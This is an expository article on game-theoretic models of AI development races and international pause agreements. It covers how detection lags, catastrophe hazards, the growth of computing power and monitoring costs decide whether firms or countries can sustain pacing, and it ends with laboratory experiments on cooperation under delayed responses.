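*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds loses 40%, and has to decide whether the die is fair. A fair die produces 20 or more losses in 50 rounds about 8% of the time, 40 or more in 100 about 2% of the time, and 400 or more in 1,000 practically never. The same rate of cheating therefore becomes easier to prove the longer it goes on, and part of any detection lag is the time the victim needs to rule out bad luck.

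Acting on weaker evidence shortens the lag but leads to false accusations. In the repeated game, suppose monitors have a 1% chance each month of wrongly reporting cheating, and every report starts a permanent race. This shortens the agreement's expected life, which has the same effect as lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.97 and reduces the longest tolerable lag from 34 months to 23.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes an early model of the AI race in which cheaters can also be found out. Two teams work through a fixed number of development rounds, earning some income in each, and the team that finishes first takes a large prize. A team that skips safety work saves money and moves faster, but it risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also has some chance of being found out in each round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

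When the prize is close, this penalty hardly matters. In one of the paper's settings, the prize is 10,000, the race has 100 rounds and each round brings an income of 4. A cheater that is found out keeps its speed and loses at most that income, which is small compared with a prize worth 100 per round. The conditions for safe behaviour do not depend on the chance of being found out. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, both teams would do better by working safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but teams that imitate whoever does best settle on safety only when the risk exceeds 78%.

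Monitoring matters in a long race, where the income from the rounds outweighs the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a heavier penalty, which takes away a cheater's income for all later rounds. This penalty works as well as guaranteed detection in every round if the race is long, but it changes nothing in a short race, because the cheater wants the prize and the penalty doesn't slow the cheater down.

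### A lead that outlasts discovery

In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the cheater keeps its lead. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its total past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at rate g, and firms that pace develop at the same speed.

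There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the leading firm rises above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which this happens. A hazard of 0.35, for example, means about a 30% chance of disaster over one unit of time. The hazard may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause if the leader is still above the threshold.

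Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂).

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. They care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. The paper notes that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

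Suppose for a moment that each firm sees the other's progress immediately and that the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two values of λ then divide the possible outcomes:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing is worth more to both firms than the safety they give up, and they race.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both prefer pacing together to racing together, but either outcome can sustain itself.
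- Above (1 − g)α, endless racing no longer sustains itself in all circumstances, because a firm that is ahead gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows down.

(If the hazard varies, the paper replaces λ in these comparisons with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

Now suppose that each firm keeps a new model hidden for a fixed time, then deploys it, which is when the rival sees it. This time is the detection lag, D, which the paper calls L. A model brings no profit and poses no danger while it is hidden. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with pacing by its rival, and then races for good.

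When the cheater's first faster model appears, the rival starts racing, but by then the cheater has a head start of D(1 − g). The rival can never close that gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. The rival's own faster models also stay hidden for a time D, and until then its public models follow the old pace, so the cheater's public lead keeps growing.

The rival's threat to race is credible if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, because racing is then the rival's best response to discovering cheating, whatever it suspects about the cheater's hidden models.

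With s as the time since the cheater deployed its first faster model, and Λ(s) as the hazard that has built up by then, the payoff from cheating is

B(D) = ∫₀^D e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)D) × ∫_D^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

The first integral covers the period when the rival's public models still follow the agreed pace, and the second covers the open race that follows. The factor e^(β(1 − g)D) is what the lasting lead adds to the cheater's profits in that race. Pacing for ever is worth

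P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Both payoffs use the same scale. A longer lag raises B(D) and leaves P(0) alone, so the firms can sustain pacing only while B(D) ≤ P(0), except that in the last of the following cases they can do so at every lag:

1. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough, because both firms rank R above C.
2. If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing lasts as long as D does not exceed a maximum, D*, at which B(D*) = P(0).
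3. If the hazard is (1 − g)α or more, pacing can last at any lag. A firm would gain nothing even if its rival never found out, so C is at least as high as T.

A race can also continue at any lag, including in the last case, because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses profits without making the disaster less likely. Fast detection makes pacing possible, but the firms still need a way to agree on it.

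### How long a delay the model tolerates

If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the formula becomes much simpler. With a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ,

B(D) = 1/a − e^(−aD) × (1/a − 1/b).

The table applies the paper's formula to invented values (α = 1, β = 0.5, g = 0.5 and r = 0.8), so its figures do not come from the paper. The last column changes one assumption, so that the rival catches up as soon as its own faster models appear.

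| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster in one unit of racing | Longest tolerable lag, D* | Lasting lead at that lag | Longest lag if the lead did not last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 26% | 0.39 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | 30% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.45 | 36% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The firms tolerate no lag at a hazard of 0.25 or less, and any lag at a hazard of 0.5 or more. If one unit of time is a year, the limits in the third column range from about five months to about two years and seven months.

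In the row for 0.35, pacing is worth 1.82 and racing from a level start is worth 1.54. A lag of 0.86 gives a cheater a lead of 0.43, which raises its profits in the open race 24% above those from a level start. Together with what it gains before the rival's response takes effect, this is just enough to make up for the danger. If the lead ended on discovery, the cheater would need a lag of 2.1 to break even, so a model that assumes this would make monitoring look good enough even at about two and a half times the lag.

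The firms can tolerate a longer detection lag when the hazard is higher. The value of pacing does not depend on the hazard, because firms that pace stay at the threshold and face no danger. A cheater is in danger from the day it deploys its first faster model and throughout the race that follows. A longer lag gives it a bigger lead, but a higher hazard shortens the time it can expect to profit from that lead before a disaster, from 3.3 units of time at a hazard of 0.30 to 2.2 at 0.45.

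This is some comfort for anyone who thinks that advanced AI is very dangerous, but the result is extremely sensitive to the assumed chance of disaster. When that chance goes from 26% to 36% in a year of racing, the tolerable lag grows almost sevenfold, and nobody can estimate the chance to within ten percentage points. Deterrence also depends on the hazard that the potential cheater believes in, and the model gives both firms the same belief. If one firm thought the hazard was 0.30 and the other 0.45, a lag of one unit would deter the second firm but not the first, so the lag has to be short enough to deter the less worried firm.

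The longest lag a firm tolerates also depends on its discount rate and the speed of safety research. At a hazard of 0.35, a firm that discounts at 1.2 instead of 0.8 tolerates a lag of only 0.51, and one that discounts at 0.6 tolerates 1.3. The speed of safety research makes an even bigger difference. At the same hazard, no lag would be short enough if the threshold rose at a quarter of full speed, while any lag would be short enough if it rose at three quarters. When safety research is fast, the firms lose little growth by pacing, and a cheater pulls ahead more slowly.

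The calculation assumes that the firms start exactly at the safety threshold. If they are already above it, they first have to pause, still in danger, until safety catches up. In the example, with a hazard of 0.35 and no detection lag, two firms that are level with each other would rather race than wait more than about 0.3 units of time. The table therefore offers little reassurance if AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety research.

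### When the news is that a rival has stopped

Delays also matter before an agreement is working. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a firm learns late that its rival has stopped developing. In their model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The danger comes from development itself, so it ends when the last firm stops.

If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm would stop even if it could keep developing while its rival stood still. It also knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too, so it need not fear that the rival will continue alone.

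When detection is delayed, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random time. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet. During the wait, a firm that stops first loses some of its profits as its rival pulls ahead, and the disaster can still happen because the rival is still developing.

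If the wait is too long, stopping first does not pay. With profits of the same form as before and a constant hazard λ greater than α, the average lag must be shorter than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

In the paper's example, with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 15 units of time. At a longer average lag, endless racing is self-enforcing because a firm that stopped alone would be worse off. Endless racing makes an eventual disaster certain. Outcomes in which both firms stop also remain possible at these lags.

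Fifteen units is a long lag compared with the race itself, which at a hazard of 1 lasts one unit on average before disaster. The news that a firm has stopped would reach its rival before disaster only about 6% of the time. A firm would still take that chance, because racing is worth only 1.2 times its current profit rate, while each firm would have 10 times that rate if both stopped at once. As in the other paper, firms tolerate longer lags when the danger is greater. The limit is 35 units at a hazard of 2 and 7 units at a hazard of 0.6.

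When news travels faster than this limit requires, every race in the example ends. But each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps developing until it learns that the first has stopped, and so finishes slightly ahead. Each firm may therefore keep racing while it waits for the other to stop. Faster news reduces the advantage of stopping second but not the danger of waiting, so the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag.

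Faster news can do harm if the firms barely trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is irrational and will never stop. Two rational firms can then either stop on the same date or stop one after the other, with the first relying on the second to follow.

Fast news helps a firm that stops first, because the rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreement to stop on a common date, because a firm that doubts its rival can keep racing past the date until it confirms that the rival has stopped. Slow news makes this dangerous, since the firm might keep racing long after its rival has stopped. Fast news shortens that period and so reduces the danger, but if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

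Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. With the paper's numbers, stopping on a common date is possible if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units of time. If the lag is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, news travels fast enough for a rational firm to risk stopping first. Better monitoring could therefore remove the possibility of stopping at first, and restore it only once the lag falls below 0.56 units.

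This effect is real, but in this example it arises only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never rules out stopping. The result still points to a weakness in agreements under which each side promises to stop once it has verified that the other has stopped, because such a promise commits both sides to waiting.

### What the two papers leave out

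Both papers study two firms, though they suggest the results may also apply to the United States and China. Agreements are probably harder to keep with more parties. Stigler took it as given that firms cannot collude when there are many of them, and tried to explain why. In the model of Han and colleagues, adding teams widens the range of conditions in which self-interest leads to unsafe development. *Racing to Ruin* extends its result for immediate news of cheating to larger groups, but its results on delayed news cover only two firms.

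The firms in both papers also know exactly how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about this and would have to estimate a hazard they have never observed.

Both papers also assume that firms observe each other accurately. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm must deploy each model after a fixed lag, and deployment shows its rival exactly how capable the model is. A real cheater could hide its best model for longer or release a weaker version. It would give up some profit but partly choose its own detection lag, unless someone such as an embedded evaluator could see inside the company. Neither paper allows for false alarms, so firms can threaten a permanent race with no risk of starting one by mistake. The repeated game with a 1% monthly error rate suggests that leaving out false alarms overstates how long a lag firms could tolerate in practice.

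The formula is based on the assumption that hidden models are harmless and useless until deployment. It understates the payoff of cheating if a cheater can use hidden models to speed up its own research, and overstates it if those models can cause a disaster while still inside the company.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that has stopped cannot restart, which rules out secret cheating. The paper suggests that this assumption matters, because if firms could resume development, the threat of doing so might prolong a race or might support an earlier stop. The paper also considers a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A higher level of background danger then prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less reason to avoid a little more risk. This is the opposite of the earlier result that danger makes restraint easier. Which result applies depends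 on whether stopping makes the firms safe.

In both papers, the two firms have the same constant top speed, so a lead stays the same size once both are racing. If the follower could copy the leader's methods, it would catch up, and the tolerable lag would move towards the values in the last column of the table. If development speeds up as computing power grows, as in Gan's model of two countries, a lag that is safe at the start of an agreement may be too long later.

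## A model in which the time to respond shrinks during a pause

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the lag that the firms can tolerate stays the same for as long as they comply. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in a November 2026 working paper that this lag shrinks during a pause. He considers two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop improving their AI models. Both keep installing chips, so a country that starts cheating in the third year has far more computing power to cheat with than one that starts in the first, and the other side has less time to respond. Gan offers this as a test for agreements such as Plan A, a proposal for a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040.

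### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower gains ground by doing its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, attributes much of China's progress to algorithms that Americans discovered and to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

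In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. (In the repeated game δ was the discount factor. Here it is the diffusion rate.) If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the catch-up time T* follows in three steps:

1. The gap G shrinks at the rate a + δG.
2. After t months the gap is therefore G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
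3. Setting this to zero gives T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

A six-month lead means the follower would close the gap in six months at its current speed. It takes longer because the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. Suppose δ is 13.3% a month and u is 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at first. After six months the follower has closed only 69% of the gap and is moving at less than half its original speed. It catches up after 12 months, by which time it is relying on its own research and moving at a fifth of its original speed.

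This reconciles a six-month lead with a 12-month catch-up time, but it doesn't show that either figure is right. Gan took both from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that China is about four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. He then worked out how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion, a share nobody has measured. With a 12-month catch-up time, it would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

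In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up because its computing power grows and better AI models help with the work. When fitted to the same two targets, the full model has a diffusion rate of 10.6% a month and an initial diffusion share of 81%.

A leader could use those 12 months to pause alone. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses for a year and spends it on safety research. A longer pause would let the follower overtake, so the leader needs an agreement to pause for more than a year. If both countries pause, the chance is 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36.

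These percentages are weakly supported. Gan fitted them to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk. They also require an assumption about how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, points out that nobody has measured this. Finally, the percentages assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it reaches that milestone too, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

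Limits that the leader imposes only on itself can raise the global chance of catastrophe. In the simulations, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from its own development but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mainly when its models are very capable, so the follower can catch up and two countries then develop the most dangerous models at once. Limiting development to 5% of the leader's computing power, with 25% reserved for safety research, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global chance to 41%.

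### How compliance uses up the time to respond

A leader that has agreed to pause starts developing again when its response to a violation takes effect or when the pause ends, whichever comes first. To be still ahead at that moment, it needs

min(D + ℓ, remaining pause) < catch-up time.

This is the timeliness test with the catch-up time as the response window W, adjusted for the end of the pause. A follower that starts cheating three months before the pause ends can cheat for only those three months, however poor the monitoring is. After restarting, the leader stays ahead if its research is at least as fast as the follower's. In the calibrated model, the leader can match that speed with less than 1% of its computing power.

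While both countries comply, neither develops its models or adopts the other's methods, so the gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that their computing power still doubles every six months, as the computing power used to train machine-learning models has since the early 2010s. In his model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so each year of compliance doubles the speed at which the follower could do research.

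As a result, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. The simple formula roughly explains this drop, since doubling a halves u, which cuts T* from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling a cuts it to 5.1. Extra chips speed up the follower's research but not its copying, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year.

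Inspectors who compared the two countries' models would notice none of this. Suppose the parties agree at the start that monitors must find any violation within a year. After a year of compliance, the follower starts to cheat, and monitors find out ten months later. The monitors have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the cheating.

A long agreement therefore needs a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier restart or some other safeguard. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when the parties relax their limits. One candidate for the restart date, based on Gan's model, is the last date on which the parties could still rely on monitors to find a violation in time.

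Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) describes the same mechanism in a more extreme form. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made AI research about five times as fast, as Plan A's designers estimate, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A detection lag of several days might then be too long. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenfold increase makes research only 3.2 times as fast.

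Both analyses support limiting chips as well as training. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. Forethought leans towards freezing computing power while software improves slowly. The drawbacks are that software spreads to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that capability gained from new methods is probably less safe than capability gained from more computing power.

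### What each country will pay for monitoring

A shorter window can end an agreement even if monitors are technically able to work faster, because faster detection costs more. Gan shows this with a game played at a single review date during the pause:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, which is the average number of findings per month if one country cheats. The follower accepts or refuses, and a refusal means an open race.
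2. If the follower accepts, each country pays ηm for the monitoring, where η is the cost per unit.
3. Each country secretly chooses whether to pause or advance.
4. If only one advances, monitors have a limited time w to find out. For a breakout by the follower, w is the catch-up time minus the response delay ℓ.
5. After a finding in time, the other country can restart or keep waiting. Restarting returns both to the race, and waiting lets the breakout succeed.

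The payoffs T, C, R and S are those of the first section, and Gan derives the conditions for an agreement from them.

*Deterrence.* Monitors catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The incentive test requires this to be at least (T − C)/(T − R). Rearranged, that gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. Halving the time w doubles the monitoring needed.

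*Participation.* A country accepts the agreement only if complying, after paying for the monitoring, is worth at least as much as racing. So C − ηm must be at least R, which gives

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

*Credible restart.* As in the first section, R must exceed S, or the victim of a breakout would not restart. If the victim survives the race, restarting gives it back its share of control over the outcome, but it has to pay for more development and accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

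The first two conditions can both hold only if w is at least ηξ/(C − R), the critical window.

In the baseline example, survival is worth 1 to each country, control over the outcome is worth 4, and two countries that share control get half each. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. With the catastrophe risks of 10%, 20% and 40% from the first section, the payoffs are:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
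- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

R exceeds S, so the restart is credible. The breakout temptation is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan sets the cost of monitoring, η, at 27, so each country will pay for at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month. The critical window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The table shows what happens during a 36-month pause if the response is immediate.

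| Month of the pause | Time to detect a breakout (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Payoff of complying, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9, the last date at which Gan's game supports an agreement. Even before then, an agreement is possible but not guaranteed. Racing is also an equilibrium, in which both countries advance because each expects the other to.

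This is the weak monitoring described in the first section. Its 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter cheating, but 68% of attempted breakouts still succeed.

The countries could buy only a little more monitoring. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring they would both pay for would catch 49% of breakouts within the 12 months. By Gan's formulas, the cost per unit of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to below 8 to catch 90%. So in this example an agreement can make cheating unprofitable on average, but it can't make an attempted breakout likely to fail.

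### What moves the date

The date depends on the cost of monitoring more than on almost anything else in the example.

| Change from the baseline | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month that supports an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.79 | Never |
| Response delay of one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Response delay of two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
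| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 6.89 | 19.1 |

At half the cost, the agreement lasts until the remaining pause is shorter than the catch-up time. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies.

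Each month of response delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Preparations for a quick restart, such as keeping staff and chips ready, could therefore lengthen the agreement considerably. They would also make cheating easier for the country that made them, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

Under matched safety research, the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In the simulations, this lowers the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month joint pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game. Complying is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so a breakout is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The agreement gains more than six months, and the gain remains unless checking the research makes monitoring over 27% more expensive.

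Restrictions on the follower also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the diffusion rate, for example through better security at the leader's AI companies, raises the catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through export controls on chips, raises it to 13.5. Gan doesn't model the possibility that a follower might not sign an agreement on those terms.

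It is uncertain how quickly computing power would grow during a real pause. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest in it, since a company that can't train new models may want fewer chips. The agreement could also set the growth rate. Rodriguez and Cox say Plan A would cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on computing power. For 2034 to 2040, Forethought quotes a range from about 26% a year to roughly that cap. At those rates, computing power would multiply by 3 to 32 over five years. The same growth takes 10 to 30 months in Gan's example. At the low end, a five-year pause would end long before the window became too short, and at the high end it would continue long after that point. Plan A would also pause at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example does, so his dates don't apply to it directly.

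### Rivals that are nearly equal

The baseline follower is very weak. Its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be with the same model. Under the square-root rule, that speed takes 1.7% of the leader's computing power. The follower keeps up by copying the leader, which stops working as the gap closes. In the next table, the follower is still six months behind but does more of its own research and less copying.

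| Speed of the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Initial share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month that supports an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% (equal computing power) | None | 4.4 | Never |

Forethought puts the United States' share of the world's computing power before Plan A takes effect at 80% and China's at 8%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do research at about 32% of the leader's speed, which falls between the second and third rows. The agreement would then last less than eight months rather than almost 19. The baseline is the favourable case, though it may still be right if China uses its chips poorly or spends few of them on research.

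A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Whether such rivals could start an agreement depends on the cost of monitoring. At the baseline cost, the follower would have to be at least 11.6 months behind. At half that cost, a six-month gap would be enough, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

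If the two countries are equally capable, as developers A and B were in the first section, a cheater is ahead from the first day. There is then no window unless someone defines how large a lead is decisive. Suppose a lead is decisive once the cheater has made as much progress as full-speed development makes in its first Δ months. After d months of compliance, the window is

W = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)],

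where γ is the growth rate of research speed, ln 2/12 a month in the example.

In the first section, a decisive lead of six months gave A a six-month window under a complete pause. If computing power grows during the pause, that window shrinks to 3.3 months after one year and 1.7 months after two years. With the baseline payoffs and costs, A and B could never start an agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, they could maintain one until about month 11. With a decisive lead of 12 months and the baseline cost, an agreement could last until month 12.4.

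The same formula exposes a weakness in the main example. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to catch a cheating leader, although the leader's computing power grows too. If a cheating leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to win, the follower's time to respond runs out first, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The date stays at month 18.9 only if the leader needs at least 15.5 months' worth of progress.

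Unequal stakes can make the last date earlier or later. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from complying and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, it would be month 2.9. If the leader could expect only 45%, the follower would gain more from complying and the agreement could last until month 25.7.

### How far the dates can be trusted

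The dates are sensitive to the payoffs, which Gan chose rather than estimated, and no government could say what its rival's payoffs are. If control were worth three times as much as survival instead of four, his formulas would give a critical window of 4.6 months, and the agreement could last until about month 30. If it were worth five times as much, the critical window would be 8.1 months, and the agreement could last until about month 14. If it were worth only twice as much, a state would gain no more from a breakout than from complying, and nobody would need monitoring to deter one.

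A more basic problem is that overtaking a paused leader may not gain the follower anything. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause draws level after 12 months. Even if the leader never notices and restarts on schedule in month 36, the leader reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and it has had nobody to copy since it took the lead. The result therefore requires a temporary lead to be valuable in itself, which it could be if, for example, the follower could use its better models to cripple the leader's data centres before the leader restarted. If only finishing first matters, a breakout by this follower would fail even with no monitoring, and only a breakout by the leader would be a threat.

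The calibrated follower is again a special case, though. A follower that did its own research as fast as the leader would lose almost none of a two-year head start this way.

The catastrophe risks in the game are also lower than those in the simulations. Gan reruns the game with the simulated figures, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. At first the threat to restart is not credible, because a leader that discovers a breakout would rather wait than enter a race that will probably end in catastrophe. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and at the baseline cost an agreement is possible from then until month 10.4.

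In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain because it reduces what a cheater can expect to gain. Here it can make restraint harder to sustain, because it also makes the victim reluctant to respond. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the restart is credible from the first day, but a pause avoids less harm, so the countries will pay less to monitor it. The agreement is then possible only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the cost. At either level of risk, the agreement ends much sooner than in the main example.

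The model's other simplifications mostly make the agreement look easier to sustain. The game has no discounting, and a catastrophe can happen only at the end. If future losses were discounted or a catastrophe could happen earlier, a late discovery would hurt the cheater less, and deterrence would need more monitoring. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the danger of revealing secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. However, Gan notes that countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it, and that verification technology may improve.

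The game also assumes that every finding is true and public. At the repeated game's rate of 1% a month, a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. A country that restarts immediately after a false alarm could end a working agreement by mistake. Checking the alarm first would add to the delay, and each month of delay already shortens the agreement by four months.

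## Experiments on cooperation when responses are delayed

In the models so far, each party works out its best choice exactly. To see how real people behave, economists have paid volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma and varied how soon a player can respond to a partner's cheating.

### One-minute games with forced delays

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reports the most direct test. Undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 60-second games on computers in anonymous pairs. Players could switch at will between cooperating and defecting (the usual word for cheating in these games), and they earned points according to both players' current choices. Everyone got a new random partner after each game. The results below exclude the first 12 games of each session, when players were still learning.

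Mutual cooperation for a full game paid C = 10 points, and mutual defection paid R = 4 or 8. When only one player defected, the defector earned at the rate T = 14 or 18 and the cooperator at the rate S = 0. In the continuous version, players saw each other's choices immediately, and the median player answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds. A slower version divided the game into eight steps of 7.5 seconds. Players learned their partner's choice only at the end of a step, so a player who defected against a cooperator earned at the rate T for 7.5 seconds before the partner could respond. In a third version, each player made a single choice for the whole game.

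The table gives the median share of the game that pairs spent in mutual cooperation. The third column shows the threshold from the incentive test, (T − C)/(T − R).

| T | R | Incentive-test threshold | Continuous | 7.5-second steps | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 40% | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 57% | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 67% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 80% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

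With 7.5-second steps, cooperation falls as the threshold rises, as the incentive test suggests. Four rows are too few to rule out other explanations, but the effect of R is large. When R was 8, defectors lost little once their partner responded. This weak punishment was enough to sustain cooperation when the response was almost immediate, but cooperation collapsed when the response was slower.

Friedman and Oprea then ran three more sessions with T = 18 and R = 4, in which every player experienced delays of 30, 15, 7.5, 4, 2 and 1 second. Cooperation never became established at 30 or 15 seconds. Below 15 seconds, it rose almost linearly as the delay shrank, and at one second it was close to the level in the continuous version.

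Cooperation failed with a 15-second delay, even though a player who defected immediately against a partner willing to cooperate would have averaged 7.5 (18 for a quarter of the game and 4 for the rest), compared with 10 for cooperating throughout. But nobody can punish a defection in the last 15 seconds, so both players want to defect then. Each therefore gains by defecting one step earlier than the other, and repeating this reasoning moves the first defection back to the start.

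Standard theory applies this argument at any delay, so it predicts no cooperation even at one second, but the players cooperated far more than that. Friedman and Oprea explain this by assuming that people will give up a small part of their earnings. A player who cooperates until the partner defects earns at most (T + R − C)τ less than a player who guessed the partner's timing perfectly, where τ is the delay as a share of the game. In these sessions, that maximum loss is 0.2 points out of 10 at a one-second delay, 1.5 at 7.5 seconds and 6 at 30 seconds. Most people can ignore a loss of 0.2 points, but not a loss of 6.

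With some further assumptions about when players stop cooperating, the predicted median share of cooperation is

1 − √2 × τ × T/(C − R).

For T = 18 and R = 4, the formula predicts 93% cooperation with one-second steps, 86% at two seconds, 72% at four, 47% at 7.5, and none at 15 or 30. The observed medians were close to these predictions. But the formula describes only one of many possible equilibria, and it underestimated cooperation under the easiest payoffs, predicting 59% with 7.5-second steps when the observed figure was 75%.

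### When nobody knows the end date

Developers in a race don't know exactly when it will end. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, compared known and random end times in an experiment with 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Players could switch actions every 0.16 seconds. Some knew that each game would last exactly 60 seconds, or exactly 20. For others, a random draw could end the game at any moment, and games lasted 60 or 20 seconds on average. The payoffs per second were C = 1, T = 2, R = 0 and S = −2.

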